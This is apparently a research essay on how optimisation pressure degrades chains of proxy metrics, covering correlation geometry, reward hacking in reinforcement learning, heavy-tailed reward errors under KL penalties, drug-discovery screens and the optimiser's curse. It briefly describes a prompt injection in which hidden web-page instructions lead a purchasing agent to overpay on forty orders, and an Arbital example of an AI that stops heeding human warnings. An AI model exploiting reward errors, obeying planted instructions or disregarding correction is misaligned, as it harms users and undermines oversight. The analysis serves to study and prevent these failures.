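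Suppose ratings depend equally on whether the assistant solved the problem and on how friendly it was, and that these are unrelated. Ratings then correlate with solved problems at 0.71. Suppose also that the reward model scores friendliness minus 0.2 times solution quality, perhaps because answers that solve problems tend to be terse. Its scores have a moderate correlation of 0.55 with ratings, but a correlation of −0.20 with solved problems. Using this reward model to choose an assistant from 1,000 candidates would give an average goal value of −0.64, which is worse than choosing at random.

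Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, warns against "the mistaken assumption that correlation is transitive". High-school grades correlate with success at college, and a pupil who picks easier classes will, other things equal, get higher grades, but will not do better at college as a result. Manheim proposes measuring the relation between the pupil's choices and college success directly. He admits that this is a much larger project, and that people can only measure college success fallibly.

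### Adding angles

Longer chains are easier to follow if we draw each measure as an arrow, with the correlation between two measures equal to the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 1 is an angle of 0°, a correlation of 0.9 is about 26°, and no correlation is 90°. Beyond 90°, the correlation is negative.

The angle between the first and last arrows of a chain is at most the sum of the angles between neighbours, so if that sum is below 180°, the lowest possible correlation between the first and last arrows is the cosine of the sum. The table compares this worst case with independent errors for chains in which each link has a correlation of 0.9. The goal values are for the best of 1,000 options.

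| Links | Correlation, independent errors | Goal value | Correlation, worst case | Goal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 2.92 | 0.90 | 2.92 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 2.62 | 0.62 | 2.01 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 2.36 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 2.13 | −0.23 | −0.75 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1.91 | −0.63 | −2.05 |

Three links of 0.9 still guarantee a positive result, and four do not. The worst case isn't exotic. It needs only one unwanted quantity F, unrelated to the goal, towards which every level leans:

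- M1 = 0.90 G + 0.44 F
- M2 = 0.62 G + 0.78 F
- M3 = 0.22 G + 0.98 F
- M4 = −0.23 G + 0.97 F

Each proxy correlates with its predecessor at 0.9, so a team that compared each proxy with the one before it would approve all four links. If F is friendliness, the company has moved in equal and defensible steps from rewarding solutions to rewarding friendliness at the expense of solutions.

How likely is this? It requires every link to err in the same direction. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* notes that two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, and when each new error is perpendicular to the earlier ones the cosines multiply, as they do for independent errors. Five links of 0.9 then make a total angle of 54° instead of 129°. Proxies that go wrong for unrelated reasons should therefore lose ground at roughly the geometric rate. But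 the reasons are often related. The same raters may label the training data, write the guidelines for the next model and judge whether its outputs look right, and any shared taste of theirs turns every link the same way. (The errors need not be recursive for this. A common cause outside the chain is enough.)

Raising each link's correlation from 0.9 to 0.99 helps less in the worst case than it does when errors are independent. With independent errors, the chain loses half its correlation with the goal after about 69 links instead of about seven. In the worst case, the longest chain that guarantees a positive correlation grows only from three links to eleven. This limit depends on the angle between successive proxies, which for correlations near 1 shrinks with the square root of the correlation's shortfall from 1. To double the number of links it can trust, a team therefore has to remove three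 quarters of the shortfall at each link.

### Effort pointed the wrong way

Economists who study pay use the same geometry. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, models an employee who divides effort among several tasks, and describes any performance measure by its risk and its distortion, which is measured by a cosine. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, gives the algebra behind the cosine.

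Let the list d record how much a unit of effort on each task is worth to the employer, and let y record how much it raises the performance measure. The employee receives s for every point on the measure and bears a cost of half the sum of the squared efforts. The employee then puts effort into the tasks in proportion to y, although the employer would like it in proportion to d. If the employer sets the best possible s and the employee does not mind risk, the pair keep a share

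$$\frac{(d \cdot y)^2}{(d \cdot d)(y \cdot y)} = \cos^2\beta$$

of the surplus that a perfect measure would have allowed, where β is the angle between d and y. A cosine of 0.9 preserves 81 per cent. Three such links whose distortions all lean the same way could leave less than 5 per cent.

Noise has a different effect in this model than it had in selection. An employee who is paid on a noisy measure still knows which tasks raise it, so random error does not turn y away from d. It does harm only if the employee dislikes risk, and Budde's formula puts that loss in a separate factor. A chain of five unbiased but noisy instruments would therefore make selection by M5 much less effective but would not misdirect the effort of an employee paid on M5. How much is lost along a chain depends on whether somebody selects by the last proxy or works towards it.

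Beyond 90° the cosine is negative but its square is still positive, because an employer who knew the true angle would set a negative s and pay people for scoring badly. With the worst-case chain of four links, this would recover about 5 per cent of the surplus. An employer who trusted the chain would instead pay for high scores, which would cause damage.

Budde's main point is that the plain cosine is right only if the tasks are independent and equally hard. In one example, work on either of two tasks makes the other easier, and the employer values only the first. A measure that rewards both equally has a squared cosine of one half, but it preserves three quarters of the surplus because the employee would have spread effort over both tasks anyway. The angles that matter are between the actions people end up taking, so comparing the metrics alone can overstate or understate the loss.

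### A stopping rule that needs the angle

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* applies the idea to agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state of its environment. We can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Its total reward is the sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards, so a reward function is again an arrow. The paper removes the parts of each reward that no policy can influence, then measures the angle between what remains of the true reward and of the proxy. The angle is zero exactly when the two rank all policies in the same order.

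In this setting, optimising a proxy can reduce the true reward even when the angle between them is below 90°. The possible frequencies form a solid with flat faces. Optimisation that starts inside the solid first moves straight in the direction of the proxy, and the true reward rises. When it reaches a face, it has to turn and follow the surface, and the new direction may lower the true reward. The paper tested this in small simulated environments, such as grids and random mazes of states, with proxies made by blending the true reward with a second, randomly drawn one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments.

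If we know that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, we can avoid lowering the true reward by stopping as soon as the gain in proxy reward, per unit of change in the policy's frequencies, falls below sin θ times the fastest rate at which the proxy could rise. If the next step makes an angle α with the proxy, it could make an angle as large as α + θ with the true reward. Once that sum passes 90°, the step could lower the true reward. This happens when cos α is smaller than sin θ, which is the stopping condition, because the proxy rises at cos α times its fastest rate.

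For a chain, the safe value of θ is the sum of the angles over all its links. If we treat each link of 0.9 as an angle of 26° of the kind the paper uses, then with one link the optimiser must stop when progress falls below 44 per cent of the fastest rate. With two links the threshold is 78 per cent, and with three it is 98 per cent, which permits hardly any movement after the first turn. With four links the sum is 103°, and even the first step might do harm. The paper states its theorem for angles up to 180°, but the condition can only be right up to 90°. The sine falls after that, so entering 103° would give a slightly more lenient rule than for three links.

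The paper also offers a training objective that penalises a policy for the part of its frequencies that does not point along the proxy. The penalty's weight is proportional to tan θ, which is 0.48 for one link of 0.9, 1.27 for two and 4.52 for three, and grows without limit as θ approaches 90°.

The stopping rule prevented the fall in true reward in every experiment, but even with one link it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss was smaller when θ was small, so a chain that widens θ should increase the loss.

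Setting θ too high only wastes reward, but if it is too low, the guarantee fails, and in the worst case the agent does as much damage as one that never stopped. With a chain, it is easy to set θ too low. The paper suggests estimating θ from the learning algorithm and the amount of training data. For the support company, that would give the angle between the reward model and the ratings but leave out the angle between the ratings and solved problems. The paper also suggests estimating θ directly from a costly evaluation of the true reward, such as expert judgement, which removes the need to add up the angles. If two links of 0.9 have independent errors, the ends of the chain are 36° apart, and a company that measured this could use a threshold of 59 per cent instead of 78.

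### Every imperfect link can be gamed

A 2022 theorem by Skalse, Howe, Krasheninnikov and Krueger suggests that no useful link can be guaranteed good enough to make a stopping rule unnecessary. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* summarises the theorem as showing that, in any environment and for any true reward, it is impossible to construct a non-trivial proxy that is guaranteed to be unhackable. A proxy is *hackable* if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward, and it is trivial if it rates all policies alike.

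The picture with arrows makes the result plausible. If two rewards point in even slightly different directions, some direction between "forward along the proxy" and "backward along the true reward" slightly increases the proxy reward and slightly decreases the true one. A policy that mixes all its actions lies inside the solid, so it can move a short way in any direction, including that one. The only exception is when the angle between the rewards is zero, in which case the proxy ranks all policies as the goal does.

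By the theorem, every link in the chain can be gamed unless it is a perfect copy or trivial. Some change to the assistant raises its score on M2 but lowers it on M1, and another raises its score on M1 but lowers it on G. A chain of perfect links preserves the exact ranking. Errors in imperfect links could also cancel by luck, with M2 undoing the error in M1, but no one could count on this.

The theorem proves that a harmful change exists, but not that an optimiser will find it or that the harm is large. Four fifths of the simulated experiments showed no fall at all. The theorem also depends on having the full range of policies. If the company could deploy only three versions of its assistant, two quite different measures might well rank them in the same order, and then switching to a version that scored higher on one measure could not lower the score on the other.

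### A fixed loss for every hop

A rough version of the geometric model has long existed for organisations. In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson described a firm in which only a fixed fraction of a manager's intentions survives each step down the hierarchy. He used the compounded loss of control to explain why firms do not grow without limit.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, make the same calculation for AI agents that delegate work to one another. A user instructs an orchestrating agent, which instructs a specialist, which calls a tool. If each hop preserves the user's intent with probability 1 − ε, the share lost after k hops is

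$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

With an assumed loss (ε) of 3 per cent per hop, the total loss is 14.1 per cent after five hops and 26.3 per cent after ten. Darapaneni and colleagues call the model conceptual and list how losses compound along real chains of agents among their open questions.

They do explain why there should be a loss even when the agents have no interests of their own. The instructions are never complete, so an agent told to resolve tickets quickly may close them unresolved. The agent also reads material that its principal never sees, and the principal sees the results but not the reasoning behind them. To limit the damage, they propose that no agent should pass on more authority than it received.

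The formula uses the same multiplication as the product of correlations, so it is optimistic in the same way. If the correlation at each hop were 0.97 and the errors were all in the same direction, the 14° angles would add up to 98° at the seventh hop. The correlation with the original goal would then be negative, and the chain would work against the user.

A constant loss is unlikely in practice for several reasons. One is that the formula assumes lost intent is never recovered, but a misread yes-or-no instruction can be misread back again. With a 3 per cent chance of a flip at each hop, the right instruction arrives after ten hops about 77 per cent of the time. The formula gives 74 per cent, so in this respect it slightly underestimates how much intent survives.

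Shared causes have the opposite effect. In an example from Darapaneni and colleagues, a purchasing agent reads a vendor's web page that contains hidden instructions to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent then places forty orders at 20 per cent above the market price before the monthly review. A single misreading causes all forty mistakes. If the agents further down a chain read the same page, or rely on the same underlying model, their failures will also be correlated, and multiplying separate probabilities will give the wrong answer.

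The loss at a link also depends on any selection that came before it. In the one-link example, the correlation of 0.9 fell to about 0.54 among the top one per cent. A team that validates a link on ordinary cases and then uses it on cases that have already been selected will find it much weaker than expected. If a proxy's errors are occasionally enormous, the loss also changes with optimisation pressure, so no fixed percentage can describe it.

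### Drug discovery as a chain

The search for new medicines is probably the best-studied long chain of proxies. A company that wants a drug to help patients may begin by measuring how strongly thousands of molecules bind to one protein, then test the best of them in cells and animals, and take a few into clinical trials. *Reductionism and proxy failure: From neuroscience to target-based drug discovery*, a 2024 commentary, argues that researchers who reduce a phenomenon to lower-level components gradually move from observing the phenomenon to optimising the components, and that these proxies "progressively diverge" from it. Its example is the shift from older methods, which looked for effects in whole organisms, to target-based discovery, which starts from a molecular target.

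Scannell and Bosley (2016) quantify such a process in *When Quality Beats Quantity*. They try to explain why the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, even though the tools improved enormously. DNA sequencing, for example, has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. They focus on *predictive validity*, the correlation between a test's results and the outcome it is meant to predict, and assume bell-shaped distributions, as in the calculations above.

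Scannell and Bosley also describe how each stage in the chain is checked only against the next. Researchers check the laboratory screen against animal tests and the animal tests against clinical trials, and only candidates that pass the trials reach the regulator. Nobody ever measures most of the correlations between stages further apart. A screen that predicts animal results well can therefore look like a success for years while adding nothing to the share of candidates that will eventually win approval. This is the non-transitivity problem in industry, and Scannell and Bosley warn that a test isn't valid merely because it agrees with other tests.

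Their main result compares the quality of a test with the number of molecules put through it. Over much of the range they examine, raising the correlation by 0.1, say from 0.4 to 0.5, increases the proportion of correct decisions more than testing ten times as many molecules does, and in some cases more than testing a hundred times as many. When the correlation is very low, increasing throughput by several orders of magnitude makes almost no difference.

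The bell-curve model gives a similar answer more simply. When the proxy has a correlation of 0.6 with the goal, the top-scoring option out of 1,000 has a goal value of 1.94. With a correlation of 0.5, it would take more than 11,000 options to match that. A company that adds a faster imitation model to a proxy chain to score more drafts therefore needs a large gain in speed to make up for a modest loss of accuracy.

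Scannell and Bosley also simulate several tests in a row. A good candidate is one in the top tenth on the final outcome, and each test passes the top tenth of the original candidates. One test with a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome requires 14 candidates for every good one it finds. Two tests require 33 if they correlate at 0.7 with each other and with the outcome, and three require 70 if those correlations are all 0.6. A larger share of the single test's selections are also correct.

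These sequential tests differ from a pure proxy chain because a candidate has to pass all of them and each has its own correlation with the outcome. Extra tests can therefore help, especially if they correlate with the outcome but not with each other. But a second test that correlates strongly with the first and only weakly with the outcome can make the decisions worse.

All of this comes from a model, and the historical explanation built on it is a hypothesis. Scannell and Bosley suggest that validity has fallen over time because the best laboratory models lead to cures, after which research moves to diseases whose models are poor. The proxies in use would then be worse overall, but no individual proxy would have become worse under pressure, so this is not a Goodhart effect in the strict sense. They also suspect something closer to a Goodhart effect, that companies pursue speed and volume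 because these are easy to count and report to managers, while validity is an educated guess.

Field evidence on single links is patchy but suggests large losses. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites a finding that only about a third of highly cited animal research carried over to randomised human trials. For stroke, it reports no evidence that animal results carry over to patients, despite heavy investment. Such differences between diseases suggest that the loss from animals to people is not constant.

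Scannell and Bosley doubt that anyone can measure validity precisely, because nobody can give thousands of untested molecules to people to check the screen's results. For diseases that already have approved treatments, they propose running known drugs back through successive laboratory models and recording how each stage's results correlate with the next stage's and with outcomes in patients. These measurements would show whether different stages tend to err in the same direction, which correlations between neighbouring stages alone cannot show.

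## Chains with rare, very large errors

The chain calculations above assumed bell-shaped errors, which are almost never very large. Even a full set of correlations between stages, of the kind Scannell and Bosley want to measure, would reveal little about an error that occurs once in ten thousand cases. But an optimiser that picks the highest-scoring of ten thousand options may well pick one with such an error. Whether strong optimisation merely achieves less than the scores suggest or undoes its own gains depends largely on how quickly errors become rarer as they get bigger.

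### Light and heavy tails

If two people's heights add up to four metres, both are probably about two metres tall. If two people's fortunes add up to a billion pounds, one of them probably owns nearly all of it. Heights have a light tail and fortunes a heavy one, where the *tail* is the probability of exceeding x when x is large. For a standard bell curve, exceeding 8 is about fifty billion times less likely than exceeding 4. For a power law in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, it is only eight times less likely, and every further doubling divides the chance by eight again. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the standard definition, by which an error X is heavy-tailed if

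$$e^{tx}\,P(X > x) \to \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0.$$

In words, its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

To see why this matters, let M = G + X, with the error X independent of the goal, and keep only the options with M above a threshold m. An option with goal value g survives if its error exceeds m − g. Compared with an option worth 0, an option worth 1 is therefore more likely to survive by the factor

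$$\frac{P(X > m-1)}{P(X > m)}.$$

For a standard bell curve, this factor is about 110 at m = 5 and about 15,000 at m = 10, so harder selection increasingly favours good options. For the power law, it is 1.95 at m = 5, 1.37 at m = 10 and 1.03 at m = 100. Very strict selection under the power law barely distinguishes good options from bad ones, since almost every option that survives does so because of a huge error.

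The factor never falls below 1, because a better option never needs a larger error than a worse one to reach the same score on M. So as long as the error is independent of the goal, selecting by M cannot do worse on average than picking at random, however heavy the error's tail. At worst, it loses the gain that milder selection would have produced.

### Weak and strong forms of the law

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* classifies Goodhart's law as weak or strong by how the correlation between M and G changes among the best-scoring fraction α of options as α shrinks. The law is *weak* if the correlation goes to about zero, which makes further optimisation useless, and *strong* if the correlation becomes negative, which makes further optimisation counter-productive.

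The exponential distribution is the borderline case. Its survival factor is the same at every threshold, so with a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, stricter selection eventually stops raising the average goal value. If M and G have a correlation of 0.9, the average levels off at about 0.86 once only the top 14 per cent are kept.

The law becomes strong when the goal is the same but the error follows a power law. If the error's density falls as x^−3.5, errors above a high threshold exceed it by two thirds of its value on average. To score above 11, an option worth 0 needs an error of at least 11, while an option worth 1 needs only 10. Among options that score above 11, those worth 0 therefore average 18.3 and those worth 1 average 17.7. Among the top scorers, a higher score tends to mean a worse option. As selection becomes stricter, the average goal value of the selected options first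 rises, then falls back to the average of all the options.

The effect of selection depends on how heavy the error's tail is relative to the goal's. If both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation among the top scorers tends to 1, because the highest scores come from exceptional options. If the error has the heavier tail, the correlation turns negative. The paper also gives a rough rule for how selective one can safely be. At a correlation of 0.9, it allows selection down to about the best half. That rule suits bounded goals. In the paper's example with two power laws, the harm began only at about the best one in four million, whereas under the rule it would have begun at one in 256.

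### Errors that depend on the goal

A reward model's mistakes are unlikely to be independent of quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, which appeared as a workshop poster at the machine-learning conference ICML, drops the assumption of independence. It also redefines the outcomes by what happens to the goal as the threshold on M rises:

- *No Goodhart*: M stays positively correlated with G among the top scorers, and G goes to its maximum.
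- *Benign*: the correlation goes to zero, but G still goes to its maximum.
- *Weak*: the average of G stays below some level short of its maximum.
- *Strong*: the average of G falls to its minimum.

The bell-curve chains with independent errors are benign in this sense. The power-law case with a bounded goal, which the earlier paper calls strong, counts only as weak here because the goal falls back to its average rather than its minimum.

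A strong case needs dependence, and the paper constructs one. The goal has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so it is never below 0. Given G = g, the chance that the error ξ exceeds x is

$$P(\xi > x \mid G = g) = e^{-g(u-1)}, \qquad u = (x/\eta)^{b-1}, \quad x \ge \eta,$$

where η is the smallest possible error and b > 2 sets the shape of the tail. Bad options often receive large errors and good options rarely do. To find the tail of the error by itself, we average over the goal:

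$$P(\xi > x) = \int_0^\infty e^{-g}\,e^{-g(u-1)}\,dg = \int_0^\infty e^{-gu}\,dg = \frac{1}{u}.$$

This is a power law. The integrand also shows that, among options with an error above x, the goal is again exponential, but with mean 1/u instead of 1. At high thresholds nearly all of M is error, so

$$E[G \mid M > m] \approx (\eta/m)^{b-1}.$$

With η = 1 and b = 3, options that score above 100 have an average goal value of about 0.0001, compared with 1 for a randomly chosen option.

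The paper stresses the surprising result that the goal falls faster when the tail is lighter (when b is larger). This result depends on measuring pressure by the threshold m. A larger b also makes scores above m rarer, since the fraction of options that reach m is about (η/m)^(b−1) too. The average goal value among the best-scoring fraction α is therefore about α for any b. Two companies that each kept the best-scoring one in a hundred million would do equally badly, even if their values of b differed.

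When G and the error are jointly bell-shaped but correlated, the paper finds that the effect is benign if G varies more than the error. Otherwise, selection can lower G even without a heavy tail, as it did with the reward model that favoured friendly, terse answers.

### Why a penalty for moving away may not help

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually also penalise the language model for moving away from its starting point. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method, training maximises the average reward minus β times the trained model's KL divergence from the starting model. Developers hope that the reward model's errors stay small near the outputs it was trained on.

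Kwa and colleagues prove that this hope can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed. For any such distribution of rewards, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the starting model's rewards follow the 1/x³ power law, so that one output in a billion scores above 1,000. If a new model produces such outputs once in a hundred times and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward is 15 points higher and its KL divergence is only 0.15, compared with 5.9 for the best of a thousand options. A model that instead produces outputs scoring above a million once in 100,000 times gains the same 15 points with a KL divergence of 0.0003. If the starting model's rewards followed a standard bell curve, scoring above 1,000 once in a hundred times would require a KL divergence of about 5,000.

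Neither of the two new models is any more useful, since nearly all their outputs are the same as before. If the goal has a light tail, a divergence close to zero barely changes its average. Kwa and colleagues call the result *catastrophic Goodhart*, although the goal only returns to the starting model's level and does not fall below it. By contrast, they prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of an unbounded goal, relaxing the penalty raises the goal without limit.

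The theorem for heavy tails proves that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence would more likely grow together, in which case the goal might still improve. They are more pessimistic about training that caps the divergence at a fixed value. They argue that once the reward from rare exploits is large, a policy increases its reward by giving up ordinary quality for more extreme exploits.

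### Tests on reward models

Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The rewards looked light-tailed, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences, but using the best sequence in 1 per cent of outputs would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13.35.

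This is moderately reassuring about those two models, but it concerns the tail of the reward rather than the error, which nobody could observe separately. The search also covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

Later work supports the theorem but suggests that a different penalty would help. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with *Rényi divergence*, which penalises large increases in a rare output's probability more heavily. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 11.5 for the first new model to 18.4 for the second, while KL falls. They prove that capping this divergence limits how far the average proxy reward can rise, but they do not show that the goal improves. The proof covers tails of the form exp(−x^θ), which are lighter than any power law.

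They also agree that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they made the tail heavier by raising rewards to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. A stronger reward model stood in for the goal. With a KL penalty, its score rose and then collapsed during training, while with Rényi penalties it mostly rose and levelled off. Best-of-n sampling would have picked the same answers with or without the change, because raising rewards to a power this way keeps their order. The collapse came from training to raise the average reward, which a few huge values can dominate.

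In a second experiment, the heavy tail came from training itself. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to search for strings of tokens, often nonsensical, that a reward model scored highly. The KL penalty allowed heavier-tailed rewards, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. So a reward model can look light-tailed on ordinary text but have a heavy tail when an optimiser searches beyond that text.

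In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) report that the tails of reward scores differ greatly from prompt to prompt. However, their scores are bounded, and they call a tail heavy when many answers score close to the maximum. Their results therefore don't test Kwa and colleagues' theorem, though they suggest that one overall tail estimate can hide a lot of variation between prompts.

### The heaviest link governs the extremes

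The published results all concern a single gap, though Maier and colleagues remark that the same reasoning applies to the gap between their measured and ideal objectives. The extension to n links is a new derivation, not a published theorem. Write the last proxy as the goal plus the error from each link:

$$M_n = G + e_1 + e_2 + \cdots + e_n,$$

with all the errors independent of the goal and of one another. For the usual heavy-tailed distributions, such as power laws, a very large sum almost always comes from one very large term, as with the two fortunes. So for large x,

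$$P(e_1 + \cdots + e_n > x) \approx P(e_1 > x) + \cdots + P(e_n > x).$$

If one link's error has a much heavier tail than the rest, the summed error of the chain has that link's tail. Another theorem from Kwa and colleagues then applies to the summed error. If the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter than the error's, the average goal value among options scoring above m approaches the average across all options as m grows. The quality of the other links doesn't change this limit.

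The loss can be sudden, as this example shows. Four links have bell-shaped errors, and each would give a correlation of 0.9 with the goal if used alone. A fifth link is perfect except that it overrates one answer in a thousand by at least 100 points, where a point is one standard deviation of the goal. In the power-law version, the chance that such an error exceeds x points is (100/x)³. In the fixed version, the error is always 100 points. The table gives the average goal value of the answer with the highest final score.

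| Options | Fifth link perfect | Power-law fault | Fixed fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1.80 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 2.33 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 2.77 | 0.02 | 1.08 |
| 100,000 | 3.15 | 0.01 | 1.80 |

With a hundred options, the power-law fault does little harm. With ten thousand, almost nothing remains, and only about 0.02 would remain even if the other four links were perfect. If all five links had the same fault, the decline would begin with about a fifth as many options. Later links cannot remove the fault by diluting it, because shrinking a power-law error by a constant factor makes errors of a given size rarer but doesn't change the shape of the tail.

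### Bounded errors and dependent errors

With the fixed fault, however, the goal recovers at the bottom of the table. Once a search turns up many overrated answers with the same bonus, the other links determine which one is chosen. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* found a similar rise, fall and second rise in numerical calculations with log-normal errors, but warns that the numbers may be unreliable.

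All real errors are technically bounded, since a model with a limited context can read only finitely many texts. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it over that range. A bound helps most when ordinary good answers can reach it too. A customer can give at most five stars, so a mistaken rating cannot exceed a deserved five-star one. The reward model comes next in the chain, and its scores have no such ceiling unless the company imposes one. Clipping the scores in this way has a drawback when the goal itself has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which would lose its incentive to pursue huge gains and avoid huge losses.

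Dependence can make the outcome better or worse than the heaviest-link rule implies. A later link might detect and subtract an earlier link's huge errors, which would make the total error light-tailed. Or the error might be largest for the worst options, in which case the guarantee that selection does no worse than chance no longer holds. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* constructs a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every goal value, but its tail is heavier where the goal is lower. Hard enough selection then drives the average goal value towards minus infinity.

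The paper also simulates a recommendation system whose users come to want more of what it has already shown them. The proxy underestimates this effect, yet its correlation with the goal is 0.8 across the candidate algorithms. Out of 100,000 candidates, the one with the highest proxy score has a goal value of 986, while the highest goal value is 56,539.

Light tails don't guarantee safety either when the error depends on the goal. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers right and wrong answers whose scores each follow a bell curve. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, best-of-n sampling first improves and then gets worse as n grows. When right answers average one point higher and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, the paper's formula puts the crossover at roughly 260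 samples. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and goal also explains why *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found declines, even though the reward models Kwa's team tested looked light-tailed.

### What the number of levels adds

When correlations multiply, each extra link loses a predictable share of the goal. When errors are heavy-tailed and optimisation is strong, extra links matter mainly because they raise the chance that at least one link has such an error. If each link independently has a 5 per cent chance of a heavy-tailed error, the chance of at least one is 23 per cent in a chain of five links and 40 per cent in a chain of ten. The formula, 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, is the same as for a fixed loss per link, but here it gives the share of chains that fail almost completely rather than the share of the goal that every chain loses.

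An average over many chains would hide this difference, and so would most tests of a single link. A random check of 100 answers would miss the fifth link's fault nine times out of ten. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes comparing proxy rank with true usefulness among the top scorers, which requires labelled outcomes for those options. Ordinary test accuracy is much less sensitive, since a reward model that misjudged one conversation in a thousand would lose only about a tenth of a percentage point. A company choosing evaluators by test accuracy might easily prefer that model to a safer one.

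## Choosing a metric by means of another metric

A company that picks its reward model by test accuracy runs two nested searches. The outer search selects the candidate reward model with the highest test accuracy, which is the meta-metric. The inner search selects the answer that this reward model scores highest. A flaw in the meta-metric therefore affects which of the reward model's mistakes the inner search can exploit.

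### The outer search and the inner search

Let C be the set of candidate evaluators and Â(E) the score that evaluator E achieves on a finite test. The company first chooses an evaluator Ê, and Ê then determines which of n options it takes:

$$\hat{E} = \underset{E \in C}{\operatorname{arg\,max}}\; \hat{A}(E), \qquad \hat{x} = \underset{x \in \{x_1,\dots,x_n\}}{\operatorname{arg\,max}}\; \hat{E}(x).$$

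What matters to the company is Vₙ(E), the average goal value of the best of n options when E does the choosing. Let E* be the candidate with the highest Vₙ, and E_A the candidate that would win an unlimited test. The company's loss from choosing Ê instead of E* is

$$V_n(E^*) - V_n(\hat{E}) = \underbrace{V_n(E^*) - V_n(E_A)}_{\text{criterion error}} + \underbrace{V_n(E_A) - V_n(\hat{E})}_{\text{test noise}}.$$

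This decomposition is an algebraic identity in which the middle terms cancel, not a published theorem. It is useful because the two parts need different remedies. More test data reduces the test noise but not the criterion error. The test noise can be negative, because a small test sometimes picks a good evaluator by chance.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose 100 evaluators all have a true correlation of 0.6 with the goal. The company tests each of them on its own set of 50 items, whose goal values it has paid experts to establish. The measured correlations will scatter around 0.6. Statisticians usually handle such scatter with Fisher's transformation, artanh r, which makes it nearly bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 1/√(50 − 3), or 0.146. The best of 100 draws lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the centre, so the winner's measured correlation is about

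$$\tanh(\operatorname{artanh} 0.6 + 2.51 \times 0.146) \approx 0.79.$$

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimiser's curse* in 2006. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate is probably ahead partly by luck. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, adds that the curse favours options with uncertain estimates. In its example, five actions are worth $10 each and the estimates are off by about $2, while five others are worth −$20 each and the estimates are off by about $100. Someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will get a bad one about nine times in ten. In the same way, an evaluator tested on 20 items has a better chance of a very high score than one tested on 500.

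When all the evaluators are equally good, the curse does not make the choice worse, but it makes the forecast too high. A company that believes the 0.79 and keeps the best of 1,000 options will expect a goal value of 0.79 × 3.24 = 2.56 but get 1.94. Shrinking the scores towards the mean will not fix the forecast, because the company would base the correction on the same inflated 0.79. Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction of this kind, and Arbital objects that a wide enough search will find any mistakes in its prior and variance estimates.

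In practice some evaluators are better than others. Suppose two thirds of the true correlations lie between about 0.57 and 0.63. The winner of the 50-item tests still has a measured correlation of 0.79, but its true correlation averages about 0.63, and the best candidate in the pool has about 0.67. So the outer search is worth running, but the gain is small and the winning score greatly exaggerates it. Larger tests greatly reduce the exaggeration. If all the evaluators truly correlate at 0.6, the winner's measured correlation is 0.67 with 500 items each and 0.62 with 5,000.

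### A test that shares the customers' mistakes

These calculations assumed that the test compares evaluators with the goal itself. The support company instead compares its reward models with customers' ratings, which in the earlier example depended equally on solutions and friendliness. Suppose one reward model predicts the ratings perfectly, and a second ignores friendliness and correlates with solved problems at 0.9. The first correlates with solved problems at only 0.71, but it wins the test because the second correlates with the ratings at only 0.64. The margin would be the same if the company had a billion ratings. With 1,000 answers to choose from, the first model would deliver a goal value of 2.29, compared with 2.92 for the second.

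Arbital describes an extreme case in which designers tell an AI system to treat its current objective U as an estimate of a formal target T. They hope that T captures their true values V. As the system learns more, U approaches T, but learning does not close any gap between T and V. The system then optimises for T despite that gap, which includes every mistake in the rule for working out the objective. In Arbital's example, T defines human values by reference to human brains, and a system that understands brains perfectly concludes that it should give people heroin. While the system was still unsure about T, a warning from a person could change its estimate. Once it is sure, the warning contains no new information about T.

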